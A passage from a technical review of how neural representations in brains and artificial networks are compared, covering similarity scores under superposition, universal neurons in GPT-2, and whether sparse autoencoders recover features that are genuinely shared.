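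Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested directly for shared tuning. A privileged axis is a direction in activation space that individual neurons tend to align with, so rotating the activity would lose real structure. They found consistent axes between individuals, between image and sound networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that scores based on these axes separate models that standard scores rate about equally. These results are strong evidence that the arrangements aren't arbitrary, but they don't show that the arrangements are the same, since axes can be consistent when only a minority of neurons line up.

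Some shared structure in the brain is found across populations of neurons rather than in single cells. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites Chang and Tsao's finding that about 50 shared axes describe how face cells encode identity, with each cell responding to its own linear mixture of them. Suppose two animals share 50 equally strong axes, and we record 200 cells from each, with random mixtures. The random-arrangement formula then gives an RSA score of 200/251, or about 0.80, although a one-to-one matching score would stay below 0.4. RSA misses little of the shared structure here because the features don't outnumber the cells. It is not yet known whether cells in V4, an intermediate visual area, also respond to mixtures of a small set of shared axes.

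*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of image networks and found some that recur across architectures and training goals. A dimension can recur even when no single neuron does, so this finding does not show that the networks share individual neurons.

### Universal neurons in language models

Language models allow a cleaner count, because researchers can train the same design several times. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. A neuron's best correlation might be high merely because the two layers span similar subspaces, so they subtracted a baseline from a randomly rotated version of the other layer:

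$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{c}\Big(\max_j\rho^{\,c}_{ij}-\max_j\bar\rho^{\,c}_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $c$ runs over the other four copies, $\rho^{\,c}_{ij}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $c$, and $\bar\rho^{\,c}_{ij}$ is the correlation with direction $j$ of its rotated layer. They called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, as did 4.16% of neurons in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

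The cut-off is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues say, and a neuron below it may still have a partial match. But nearly all neurons fell below it even though the models shared the same architecture and the same data, which are about the most favourable conditions possible for finding matches.

The neurons that passed tend to look as if they each hold a single feature. They fire rarely but strongly, and many have a plain interpretation, such as responding to a comma just before the current token or to a medical context. The inputs to the remaining neurons mostly follow a bell curve, which is what a sum of many independent features would produce. This fits Liu and colleagues' picture, in which a few prominent features have their own neurons and the others share neurons.

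Universal neurons are few but important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2 (2025)* tracked them through training and found that they appear early, that over 80% of them remain universal from one checkpoint to the next, and that removing them noticeably worsens the model's predictions.

### What the theory of shared axes predicts

Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, which derives shared neurons from linear agreement, seems hard to square with these low percentages. Their proof relies on the nonlinearity. A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, and if the next layer uses that neuron, the kink shows up there as well. No invertible linear map can remove a kink. So if two networks agree up to a linear map both before and after the nonlinearity, each used neuron in one must have its kink in the same place as a neuron in the other. The share of matched neurons is then at least

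$$\frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of neurons in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number that any network of the same design must use there to get its loss down to $\varepsilon$. If a task requires 60 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 60% must match.

Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues (2025) failed to find shared axes in vision transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, and the theorem gives no reason to expect shared axes in that stream's own coordinates. They should appear inside the branches that feed it. But the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues tested sit in one of those branches, and only a few per cent matched. GPT-2 may need far fewer neurons than it has, or linear maps between its copies may fit less closely than the theorem assumes. The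 theorem might also fail for GPT-2's smoother nonlinearity, although Yamins and Nayebi expect it to hold there.

Image networks do seem to show this linear agreement. Yamins and Nayebi report that Thobani and colleagues (2025) trained several networks similar to AlexNet from different random starts. Before each nonlinearity, one network's activations were nearly a linear function of another's. The linear fit was worse after the nonlinearity, but the next layer's weights restored it.

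Accurate regression between networks is more direct evidence against random arrangements than shared neurons are. If two networks arranged the same 1,000 equally strong features independently in 100 neurons each, regression from one to the other would explain only 10% of the variance. When regression predicts one network's activations well from another's, the two must have related arrangements, or a small number of features must carry most of the variance.

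### What shared neurons do to the scores

A short calculation shows how much shared tuning would help. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the neurons in two systems have identical mixtures of features, and the rest are independent Gaussian. The numerator of the RSA formula, $\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$, equals the sum of squared inner products between every neuron's mixture in one system and every neuron's mixture in the other. An identical pair contributes about $n^2$ to this sum and an unrelated pair about $n$, which leads to

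$$\mathrm{RSA}\approx\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{m+f(n+1)}{m+n+1}$$

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, sharing 4% of the neurons raises the score from 0.09 to 0.13, and sharing half raises it to 0.55. A matching score rises by almost the same amount, because each shared neuron adds a perfect pair. If most neurons are like those in GPT-2, both scores stay close to what unrelated arrangements would get. If brains and image networks share most of their tuning, both scores lose little, and feature extraction can recover little.

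The two kinds of score can also disagree, as in the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of language models by Wu and colleagues (2020) in which different architectures had similar representations overall, although their individual neurons differed. Systems with shared axes can also have a low RSA score, because duplicated neurons can lower it, as described earlier.

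### Uneven variance

All the random-arrangement scores so far assume that every feature has the same variance. The formula extends to unequal variances, but this extension is an illustrative calculation, not a published theorem.

Let feature $i$ have variance $\lambda_i$. Multiplying column $i$ of $A$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ produces the same activations from features of variance 1, so the Gram-matrix formula still applies, and the entry of $G$ for features $i$ and $j$ gains a factor $\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}$. For independent Gaussian arrangements, the averages become

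$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)=m^2\sum_i\lambda_i^2,\qquad \mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)=m(m+1)\sum_i\lambda_i^2+m\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\Big)^2$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathrm{RSA}\approx\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{m}{m+1+\mathrm{PR}},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of features that carry the variance. When all features have equal variance, PR equals $n$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The next table applies the new formula to 1,000 features in 100 neurons. In the last column, the two systems share only their ten strongest features, and the remaining 990 in each system are unique to it.

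| Variance of feature $i$ | PR | Score, all 1,000 shared | Score, only the ten strongest shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Falls as $1/\sqrt i$ | 510 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Falls as $1/i$ | 34 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

When the $i$-th strongest feature has variance proportional to $1/i$, unrelated arrangements lower the score by about a quarter instead of nine tenths. But most features then barely affect the score. Each contributes in proportion to its squared variance, so the ten strongest supply 94% of the numerator with 39% of the variance. Replacing the other 990 only lowers the score from 0.74 to 0.70.

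Regression is less lopsided. Under a standard approximation for random projections, system $a$ captures a share $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ of feature $i$, where $\tau$ is chosen so that the shares add up to $m$. For variances that fall as $1/i$, this gives a regression score of about 0.52.

Features that occur together lower the participation ratio further, because correlations make the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix more unequal. Liu and colleagues leave correlated features to future work, but the formula still holds for them in Gaussian arrangements if the $\lambda_i$ are these eigenvalues, because such arrangements have no preferred direction.

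Researchers can, without knowing the features, estimate how much the score is likely to drop, because they can measure the participation ratio of the activations, $\mathrm{PR}_{\text{act}}$. By the same averages, $\mathrm{PR}_{\text{act}}$ is about $m\,\mathrm{PR}/(m+1+\mathrm{PR})$, so the expected score is roughly $1 - \mathrm{PR}_{\text{act}}/m$. If the activity of 1,000 neurons has a participation ratio of 50, unrelated arrangements would lower the score only to about 0.95.

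Experimental evidence indicates that networks spread variance unevenly across features. In *Representation Biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which small networks learned two unrelated tasks from 32 binary inputs. The easy task was to report a single input, and the hard one was to say whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks did both perfectly on new data, using the same kind of linear readout from their last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained over half of that layer's variance, and the hard one about 5%.

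RSA scores mainly reflected the features with the most variance. A network trained on both tasks scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Even networks trained on the same hard task had low similarity scores with each other.

Lampinen and colleagues trace part of the gap to the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and the gap narrowed when they learned the hard feature first. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map connects. The networks may then differ in their intermediate features, so a low score partly reflects a real difference.

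These results support the case for comparing features, because activation scores fail to measure how many features two systems share. But they also weaken it. If a few features dominate, the scores can be too high as easily as too low, and superposition would explain only a small part of the error.

### Why larger models align more

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models align more because they compress their features less. This fits the random-arrangement formula if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. With 1,000 equally strong features, going from 100 to 1,000 neurons raises the expected score from 0.09 to 0.50. If the number of features also grows tenfold, the score stays at 0.09.

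Huh and colleagues had proposed a broader explanation in 2024, that better models converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever their architecture or type of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence was that better models agree more about which inputs are nearest neighbours. Bangachev and colleagues point out that this trend was very weak when Huh and colleagues measured it with CKA.

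Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in February 2026 that width and depth inflate scores such as CKA. When they controlled for both, the rise in CKA disappeared, while agreement about near neighbours remained. Depth matters because a search for the best-matching pair of layers has more chances to find a high score in a deeper model. The effect of width follows from the arithmetic of random tables. Two tables of independent Gaussian noise, with $N$ inputs and $m$ neurons each, have an expected linear CKA of about

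$$\frac{m}{m+N+1}$$

With 1,000 inputs, the chance agreement is 0.09 for 100 neurons and 0.80 for 4,000, even though the tables are unrelated. The formula is the same as the earlier one, with the number of inputs in place of the number of features. Testing on more inputs should help tell the two effects apart, because it removes the chance agreement but doesn't change the effect of compression.

The disappearance of the CKA trend fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' account. According to Bangachev and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues used a baseline that shuffles one system's inputs. Shuffling preserves any agreement due to width alone, so subtracting the baseline should not remove any effect of compression. If no trend remains, then probably either models store more features as they grow or compression was never a large part of the trend.

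### Why near neighbours survive

Bangachev and colleagues offer a model that accounts for both findings. A network's representation of an input $X$ is

$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that shows which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every network. The strengths $M(X)$, the arrangement $A$ and the error $\eta$ differ between networks. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each input has $k$ attributes, with strengths between $\phi/\sqrt k$ and $\Phi/\sqrt k$. Representations and the columns of $A$ have length 1. The columns overlap by at most $\epsilon_{\text{dict}}$, and the error has length at most $\epsilon_{\text{noise}}$.

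The similarity of two inputs then has a part that comes from their $s$ shared attributes, which is at least $\phi^2s/k$ and at most $\Phi^2s/k$. Interference and noise can shift it by at most

$$\beta=k\,\epsilon_{\text{dict}}\Phi^2+3\,\epsilon_{\text{noise}}$$

Their proposition says that if $\beta\le1$, then for any $\gamma>0$:

- inputs that share at least $\frac{2k}{\phi^2}\big(\beta+\frac{\gamma}{2}\big)$ attributes have a similarity of at least $\beta+\gamma$;
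- inputs with a similarity of at least $\beta+\gamma$ share at least $k\gamma/\Phi^2$ attributes.

If $k=32$, $\phi=\Phi=1$ and $\beta=\gamma=0.1$, any two inputs that share ten attributes have a similarity of at least 0.2 in every network, and any two with a similarity of 0.2 share at least four attributes. Since the attributes don't depend on the network, inputs that are close in one network are mostly close in the others. For inputs that share few attributes or none, the similarity is mostly interference and noise, which differ between networks. RSA and CKA include every pair of inputs, and most pairs are probably of this sort.

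The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it assumes the worst case. In any arrangement of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.035. With 32 attributes of equal strength, that overlap already puts the bound on interference at 1.13, above the limit of 1. But interference from random directions mostly cancels, and its typical size would be only 0.036, about what a single shared attribute contributes. Inputs that share ten attributes would still stand out clearly, so the explanation can hold even where the proposition doesn't apply.

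In this model, wider networks align better because they have more room to keep directions apart. Liu and colleagues propose a similar explanation. Across the 30 representations they tested, Bangachev and colleagues found that dictionary directions overlap less in wider networks. Random directions would also overlap less, so this finding confirms that wider networks have more room but not that the extra room causes the better alignment.

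Their evidence about noise is more distinctive. They compared language models with text-embedding models on single English words, in windows of 500 ordered from common to rare. Alignment fell as words became rarer, and the drop was roughly proportional to one over the square root of word frequency, which is how sampling error grows as data get scarcer. The pattern held when they used only words that every model reads as a single token, and when they used only one part of speech. Across all 435 pairs of representations, alignment also tended to be higher when both models had trained on more data. Larger models usually train on more data, so part of the trend with size may be unrelated to how they arrange their features.

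## Does extraction help when the true features are known?

Nobody knows the full set of features in a trained network, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found them. With synthetic data, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can see which ones a system stores, how well an SAE recovers them, and what score two systems should get. Longon et al. and Liu et al. both ran experiments of this kind and found that extraction usually raised the scores of systems that share features. Neither group set out to test whether the scores stay low for systems that don't.

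### Small autoencoders with 64 features

Longon and colleagues generated about ten million inputs with 64 features each. Every feature has a 10% chance of being active on a given input, with a random strength between 0 and 1, so 6.4 features are active on average. They then trained small networks to compress these 64 values into $N$ neurons and rebuild them:

$$\hat z=W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top z)+b$$

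$W$ has 64 rows and $N$ columns, and the activations are $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top z)$. The ReLU makes this slightly different from the linear model $y=Az$. The training error gives each feature a different weight, so when a network has too few neurons, training favors keeping the important features and dropping the rest. Longon and colleagues trained two networks at each of three sizes (8, 16 and 32 neurons), starting from different random weights.

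A network's weights show which features it represents. Row $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the network's direction for feature $i$. If only that feature is active and none of the weights in $W_i$ are negative, the network's estimate of it is $\lVert W_i\rVert^2z_i$ plus a constant. A row of length 1 therefore reproduces the feature's strength, and a row of length near 0 means that the network barely represents the feature. Longon and colleagues count a feature as shared when the product of its row lengths in the two networks is at least 1. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and it is also strict, since a feature with length 0.99 in both networks doesn't count. The number of shared features grew with the number of neurons, and at 32 neurons both networks represented nearly all 64 features.

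To compare the arrangements, they kept only the shared features' rows and paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in the other whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. Almost all of these best correlations were below 0.5, so the two networks had arranged the same features differently despite having the same design and data. A correlation just under 0.5 could still reflect some resemblance, because random weights would give best correlations of only about 0.27 with 32 neurons and 60 shared features.

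Next, they trained a separate TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network's activations, using 80% of the inputs and keeping the rest for scoring. Before comparing networks, they checked the latents against the true feature values. For each feature, they recorded its highest correlation with any neuron and its highest correlation with any latent. The average was higher for latents at all three network sizes, and the gap grew with the number of neurons.

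### Where the latents raised the scores

Replacing neurons with latents raised the soft-matching score sharply at 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it at 8. At 32 neurons, the score approached 1, roughly as expected for two networks that represent nearly all the same features. Longon and colleagues attribute the shortfall to reconstruction errors and to limits on what SAEs can disentangle.

Longon and colleagues suspect that the score fell at 8 neurons because the two networks shared few features. If so, the lower score may be more accurate than the higher one. But the score could have fallen for at least two other reasons. With 6.4 of 64 features active, the compressed-sensing threshold $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 15 neurons, so we shouldn't expect a network with 8 to store all the features recoverably. The SAE also had too many latents for such a small network. It had 64, one for each feature in the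 data, but if the network kept only 20 features, the other latents would have to stay silent, split features or respond to mixtures. Longon and colleagues removed the silent latents before scoring, but soft matching still has to match all the others.

The results were different for regression. Predicting one network's neurons from the other's latents generally worked better than predicting them from the other's neurons. Using latents for both networks usually made the score worse and helped only at 32 neurons.

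As explained earlier, regression needs extraction only on the predicting side. Extracting features on the predicted side too adds errors to the target. Suppose each latent has a correlation of 0.8 with its feature, and the errors in the two SAEs are independent. One network's latents then predict the other network's neurons with a correlation of about 0.8. But they predict the other network's latents with a correlation of only 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, because nothing in the first network can predict the errors in those latents. Longon and colleagues also suggest that the larger set of latents adds spurious dimensions that complicate the regression.

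Matching scores are affected by the same double error, but their baseline is much lower. The two middle columns of the next table give illustrative baselines, calculated for unrelated linear arrangements of 64 equally strong features rather than measured in the experiment. The last two columns show how the score changed when latents replaced neurons in both networks.

| Neurons | Matching on neurons, at most | Regression correlation on neurons | Matching with latents | Regression with latents |
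|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.35 | fell | fell |
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.50 | rose | fell |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.71 | rose | rose |

At 16 neurons, a correlation of 0.4 between corresponding latents would beat the matching baseline but not the regression baseline. That would explain why the same SAEs raised the matching score and lowered the regression score. The actual networks don't fit these assumptions exactly, since they have ReLUs and the smaller ones drop features. Still, the table shows that neuron-to-neuron matching does so badly under superposition that even poor latents can improve on it, so a rise in a matching score is weak evidence of good extraction.

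Longon and colleagues also included a control, because sparser and more numerous variables might raise a score by themselves. They replaced one of the two trained SAEs with one that still had its random starting weights. This is a sensible check on the extractor, but because both networks were trained on the same data, it can't show how trained SAEs would affect the score for two networks that have little in common.

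### Learning to compress and to recover

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether their results for random arrangements would carry over to learned ones. Two random arrangements are statistically independent, which they describe as a worst case for alignment. Compressed sensing also promises that features are recoverable without supplying a practical decoder. They therefore trained the arrangement and the decoder together, in what they call a supervised TopK SAE:

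$$y=Dz,\qquad \hat z=\mathrm{TopK}(Ey)$$

$D$ compresses 1,024 features into $m$ neurons, and $E$ maps those neurons back to estimated features $\hat z$. (Liu and colleagues call $D$ the decoder, although here it does the compressing.) Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat z$ and the true features $z$. An ordinary SAE is trained without $z$, so this tests whether the features are recoverable, not whether a researcher could find them without $z$.

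They used 32 or 64 active features per input and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. For each comparison, they trained two such systems, $a$ and $b$, on the same features from different starting weights. The training doesn't reward the systems for arranging the features in the same way, so the two learn different arrangements.

The experiment produces three curves, each showing a regression score against the number of neurons:

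- from the activations of $a$ to the activations of $b$;
- from the features that the supervised decoder recovers in $a$ to the activations of $b$;
- from the latents of an ordinary, unsupervised SAE on $a$ to the activations of $b$.

The activation curve fell as compression increased, as the theory predicts. The supervised curve stayed near 1 until there were too few neurons to recover the features. The recovery threshold, $k\ln(n/k)$, is 111 neurons for 32 active features and 177 for 64. At those sizes, regression on activations would score only about 0.11 and 0.17 for unrelated arrangements, far below the supervised scores near 1.

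But the supervised curve must approach 1 whenever recovery succeeds, because the true features perfectly predict any linear arrangement of them. The curve therefore confirms that a single matrix followed by TopK can recover features from a learned arrangement, which compressed sensing alone doesn't establish. The high alignment score follows algebraically from that recovery, so it isn't a separate finding.

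The third curve shows the unsupervised SAE, which is closer to what a researcher could use on a real network because it uses only activations. Liu and colleagues report that it recovers only part of the alignment that superposition hides, so its curve is lower than the supervised one.

The gap between the supervised and unsupervised curves shows how much performance drops when the dictionary is learned without seeing the features. Both methods read the activations with one matrix and a TopK step, so if only the unsupervised curve falls short, that doesn't mean compression has destroyed the features. The SAE has either settled on the wrong directions or learned the right ones imprecisely. It was trained on 8,192 inputs, so with 32 features active per input, each feature was active about 256 times. More data might narrow the gap, or reconstructing activations might be the wrong objective for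 finding features.

### What the extractors knew in advance

Liu and colleagues gave both kinds of SAE the true number of features and the true number active per input. Longon and colleagues gave theirs the true number of features. Researchers who study a trained network know neither number.

A wrong sparsity setting could greatly lower the matching score. Suppose each input activates 32 features but the SAE may use only 16 latents. Suppose also that the SAE has learned the correct directions and drops an arbitrary half of the active features each time. If two systems' SAEs drop features independently, corresponding latents are active together on only a quarter of the inputs where their feature is active. For features that are either on or off, the correlation between these latents is about 0.49. This would be the matching score even if the two systems had identical features and perfect dictionaries.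 In practice, an SAE with too few active latents might instead merge features that often occur together, which would make its directions wrong as well.

The on-off assumption is close to the data that Liu and colleagues used. As in their simulations with random arrangements, they kept only the largest of many random numbers between 0 and 1. The largest 32 of 1,024 such numbers are nearly all above 0.97, and the largest 64 are nearly all above 0.93. Active features therefore have almost equal strengths, and exactly the same number are active on every input, which suits TopK perfectly. Once a decoder has identified the active features, it has little left to estimate. In real data, interference from several strong features could easily hide a weak one.

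Longon and colleagues' data are less uniform, with feature strengths ranging from 0 to 1 and typically about 4 to 9 features active per input. No fixed TopK setting can be right for every input, so their gains at 16 and 32 neurons are in one way the more impressive result. But features in both experiments occur essentially independently, whereas cows and pasture often appear together in photographs. The systems in both experiments are also networks given the features as inputs, so the features are guaranteed to exist and the activations are guaranteed to be a simple function of them.

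### The test still missing

Extraction must raise scores for systems with the same features, and the scores must fall by the right amount when systems share fewer features. Testing only the first requirement isn't enough, because a method that gave every pair of systems a score of 1 would pass.

When the features are independent and equally strong, simple arithmetic gives the right amount. Let $l_a$ and $l_b$ be the numbers of features in systems $a$ and $b$, let $l_{ab}$ be the number they share, and suppose extraction is perfect. The last column uses 1,000 features in $a$, 500 in $b$ and 400 shared.

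| Score | Correct value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching between features | $l_{ab}/\max(l_a,l_b)$ | 0.40 |
| Linear CKA between features | $l_{ab}/\sqrt{l_al_b}$ | 0.57 |
| Regression, features of $a$ to activations of $b$ | $l_{ab}/l_b$ | 0.80 |
| Regression, features of $b$ to activations of $a$ | $l_{ab}/l_a$ | 0.40 |

The regression values assume that neither system gives its shared features longer directions than the others. Extracting features from only one system has a weakness. If $b$ held just 100 features, all of them also in $a$, the score from $a$ to $b$ would be 1, although $a$ has 900 features that $b$ lacks. A perfect score from one system to another shows that the target's features are a subset of the source's, so researchers need scores both ways to measure how much the two systems share.

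Liu and colleagues simulated pairs with partial overlap to show that compression can reverse the ranking of pairs, but they applied linear CKA only to the raw activations. In the first version of their paper, they varied the overlap from 0.2 to 1 and found that CKA on activations rose steadily with it at any fixed level of compression. The June 2026 version still has no partial-overlap test with SAEs, supervised or unsupervised. Activation-based scores have thus passed a simple version of this test, which hasn't been run on feature-based scores. The closest is Longon and colleagues' experiment with 8-neuron networks, which shared fewer features than the larger networks. However, overlap, compression and SAE quality all changed together, and Longon and colleagues didn't compare the score with the correct value for that overlap.

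The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would generate pairs of systems whose overlap ranges from none to complete, and vary the compression of each system separately. They would train an SAE on each system's activations without using the true sparsity or number of features, then compute the scores on new inputs, because 1,024 meaningless predictors fitted to 8,192 inputs would explain about 12.5% of the variance in those inputs by chance. The scores should match the values in the table, or at least rank the pairs correctly. A harder version would include features that often occur together, to test whether an SAE treats a feature for cows in one system and a feature for pasture in the other as the same feature.

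Extraction could rank pairs of systems in the wrong order even if it works fairly well. If each latent has a correlation $c$ with its feature and the errors in the two systems are independent, the matching score for two equally large sets of features with overlap $u$ is about $c^2u$. A pair of heavily compressed systems that share all their features, with $c=0.8$, would score 0.64. A pair of lightly compressed systems that share only 70% of their features, with $c=0.98$, would score 0.67. Extraction would have raised both scores and still ranked the pairs wrongly. To avoid this, SAEs need to be about equally accurate on all the systems in a comparison, or accurate enough on each that the differences hardly matter. On other synthetic data, however, they have recovered only a small part of the true features.

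## Do dictionaries find features that belong to the network?

A latent in an SAE trained on a real network may represent a variable that the network uses. It may also come from the SAE's random starting weights, its training objective, or patterns in the inputs that almost any network would pass on. This second possibility is the most serious doubt about comparing features, because a feature-based score might then partly measure how similar the two SAEs are or how structured the inputs are.

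### When sparse coding has one solution

If the feature directions are known, compressed sensing gives conditions under which the activations determine the active features. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask whether training would produce a network that meets them. In their model, each input has $n$ sparse features, $z$, but its correct label depends only on a compressed mixture of them, $A^*z$, with $n'$ dimensions. They prove that if a network has at least $n'$ neurons and reaches the lowest possible loss, the part of its activations that affects its predictions is linear in the features, $y=Az$, and $A$ sends the same vectors to zero as $A^*$ does. If every set of $2k$ columns of $A^*$ is linearly independent, the same holds for $A$, so the activations fit only one combination of $k$ active features.

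The compression in this proof comes from the task, not from a shortage of neurons. For networks with fewer than $n'$ neurons, Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoding is generally nonlinear, so no fixed set of directions describes it exactly. This second proof assumes that the features can vary freely within some region. Sparse features can't, so the proof doesn't rule out the linear model for such networks, but it does mean that their positive result doesn't cover them.

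Proving that features are unique also doesn't guarantee that dictionary learning will recover them accurately. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a supervised sparse decoder recovered the features almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which must also find the directions, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true features when one feature was active at a time, and did worse when more were active. By the earlier calculation for imperfect latents, two systems with identical features and dictionaries of that quality would have a matching score of about 0.86², or 0.74.

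In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) set a weaker requirement than finding the true features. Two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn nearly the same directions and latent activity, up to order and sign. If two runs differ by more than this, they can't both have found the true features.

Even two SAEs with identical directions can disagree. Take these four directions in three dimensions, each of length 1:

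$$(1,0,0),\quad(0,1,0),\quad(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.71),\quad(0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.71)$$

The first two add up to $(1,1,0)$, and so do the last two. An SAE with two active latents can therefore rebuild this activation perfectly from either pair, and the pairs share no latents. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that rebuilds the activations just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs.

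To exclude such cases, they relax the restricted isometry property so that it only has to hold for combinations of latents that occur in the data. For a set $S$ of latents with directions of length 1, they measure

$$\mathcal R(S)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|}-1$$

where $G_S$ is the block of the Gram matrix for those latents. This is the squared interference per latent within the set. They prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if they satisfy the relaxed condition, the combinations of active latents are varied enough, and the rebuilding error is close to zero. Real SAEs are some way from the last requirement. On activations scaled to length 1, the ones that Nelson and colleagues trained had errors between 0.15 and 0.24.

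They name three obstacles to stability and propose a change for each:

- Ordinary latents can't be negative, so a feature that takes both signs needs two latents with opposite directions. The new SAE keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size, whatever their sign.
- Directions may overlap too much to determine which latents should be active. A penalty on $\mathcal R(S)$ pushes them apart.
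- An encoder with one matrix and a cut-off may be too simple to find the right latents. The new encoder refines its answer in five steps.

The next table adds these changes one after another. In each cell, the first number is the average cosine between matched directions from two training runs. The second is the runs' agreement on which latents are active, calculated as the number active in both divided by the number active in either.

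| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| With signed latents | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| With five-step encoder too | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

The test on synthetic data is probably unfair to the standard TopK SAE. The synthetic features are negative half the time, so representing them would take twice as many latents as the SAE had. With all three changes, two runs agree almost perfectly on the synthetic data, which really are sparse linear mixtures.

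On real activations, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of optimising the encoder. Alternatively, real activations may not be sparse mixtures with a single solution, and a more flexible encoder may find more ways to fit them. In either case, low reconstruction error isn't evidence that an SAE has found the only solution.

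These numbers matter a lot for comparisons. Each input activates 40 latents, so an agreement of 0.40 on Pythia means about 23 of the 40 are the same in both runs. If latents were either on or off, the matching score between Pythia and itself would be roughly 23/40, or 0.57.

### What the training objective rewards

An SAE could learn the same latents in every run and still miss the network's features, because its objective may favour latents that differ from them. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out which latents are optimal for an SAE that minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on total latent activity.

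Suppose a network has a feature for dogs with direction $d$ and a feature for labradors with direction $l$, both of length 1 and at right angles. A photograph of a labrador produces $d+l$. A faithful dictionary would describe it with two latents of activity 1 each, for a total of 2. But the SAE's labrador latent can instead point along $(d+l)/\sqrt2$, with the dog latent off. This rebuilds the activation equally well with a total activity of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, so a penalty on total activity favors it. The dog latent then fires for every dog except labradors, which is called feature absorption. Fixing the number of active latents also favors the second description, because it uses one latent instead of two.

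With enough latents, the same thing happens to every breed and no general dog latent remains, which is called feature splitting. Dorrell proves that it is never optimal for one latent to fire only when another does, unless their directions are identical. So the absence of a dog latent doesn't show that the network lacks a dog feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, lists absorption and splitting among the known failures of SAEs.

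Splitting can continue until each input has its own latent. Whenever two latents describe an activation, a single latent pointing directly at it would have a lower sparsity penalty, since the length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. Given unlimited latents, there is therefore an optimal dictionary with one latent per input, though inputs that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share one. So making a dictionary bigger doesn't reveal the network's true number of features.

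Dorrell also explains why some dictionaries contain pairs of opposite latents that fire often. If a variable is active on more than half of the inputs, the most efficient code for it uses two latents that point in opposite directions.

Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE for GPT-2 small. None of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the conditions for optimality on the kind of web text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one latent that responds to islands and beaches in web text fires inside nested indentations in code, and only when a latent for indentation is also active. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, and Dorrell derived them for an idealised dictionary without a fixed type of encoder. Still, the result is a good reason to train the SAEs on the kind of inputs the comparison will use.

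Both failures can lower the score for a feature that two systems share. For rare features that are either on or off, two cases are easy to calculate:

- If one SAE has a single latent for mathematics and the other has split it into $q$ equally common parts, the best available correlation is about $1/\sqrt q$. With four parts, that is 0.5.
- If one network has features for dogs and labradors and the other only has one for dogs, absorption can happen only in the first. When labradors make up half of the dogs, the two dog latents have a correlation of about 0.71, although the networks share the dog feature exactly.

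When two networks have the same features and both SAEs absorb them in the same way, the score stays high. The high score correctly reflects that the networks share features, but the matched latents are not the networks' features.

### Training the extractor twice

The simplest test of an extractor is to run it twice on one network. Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

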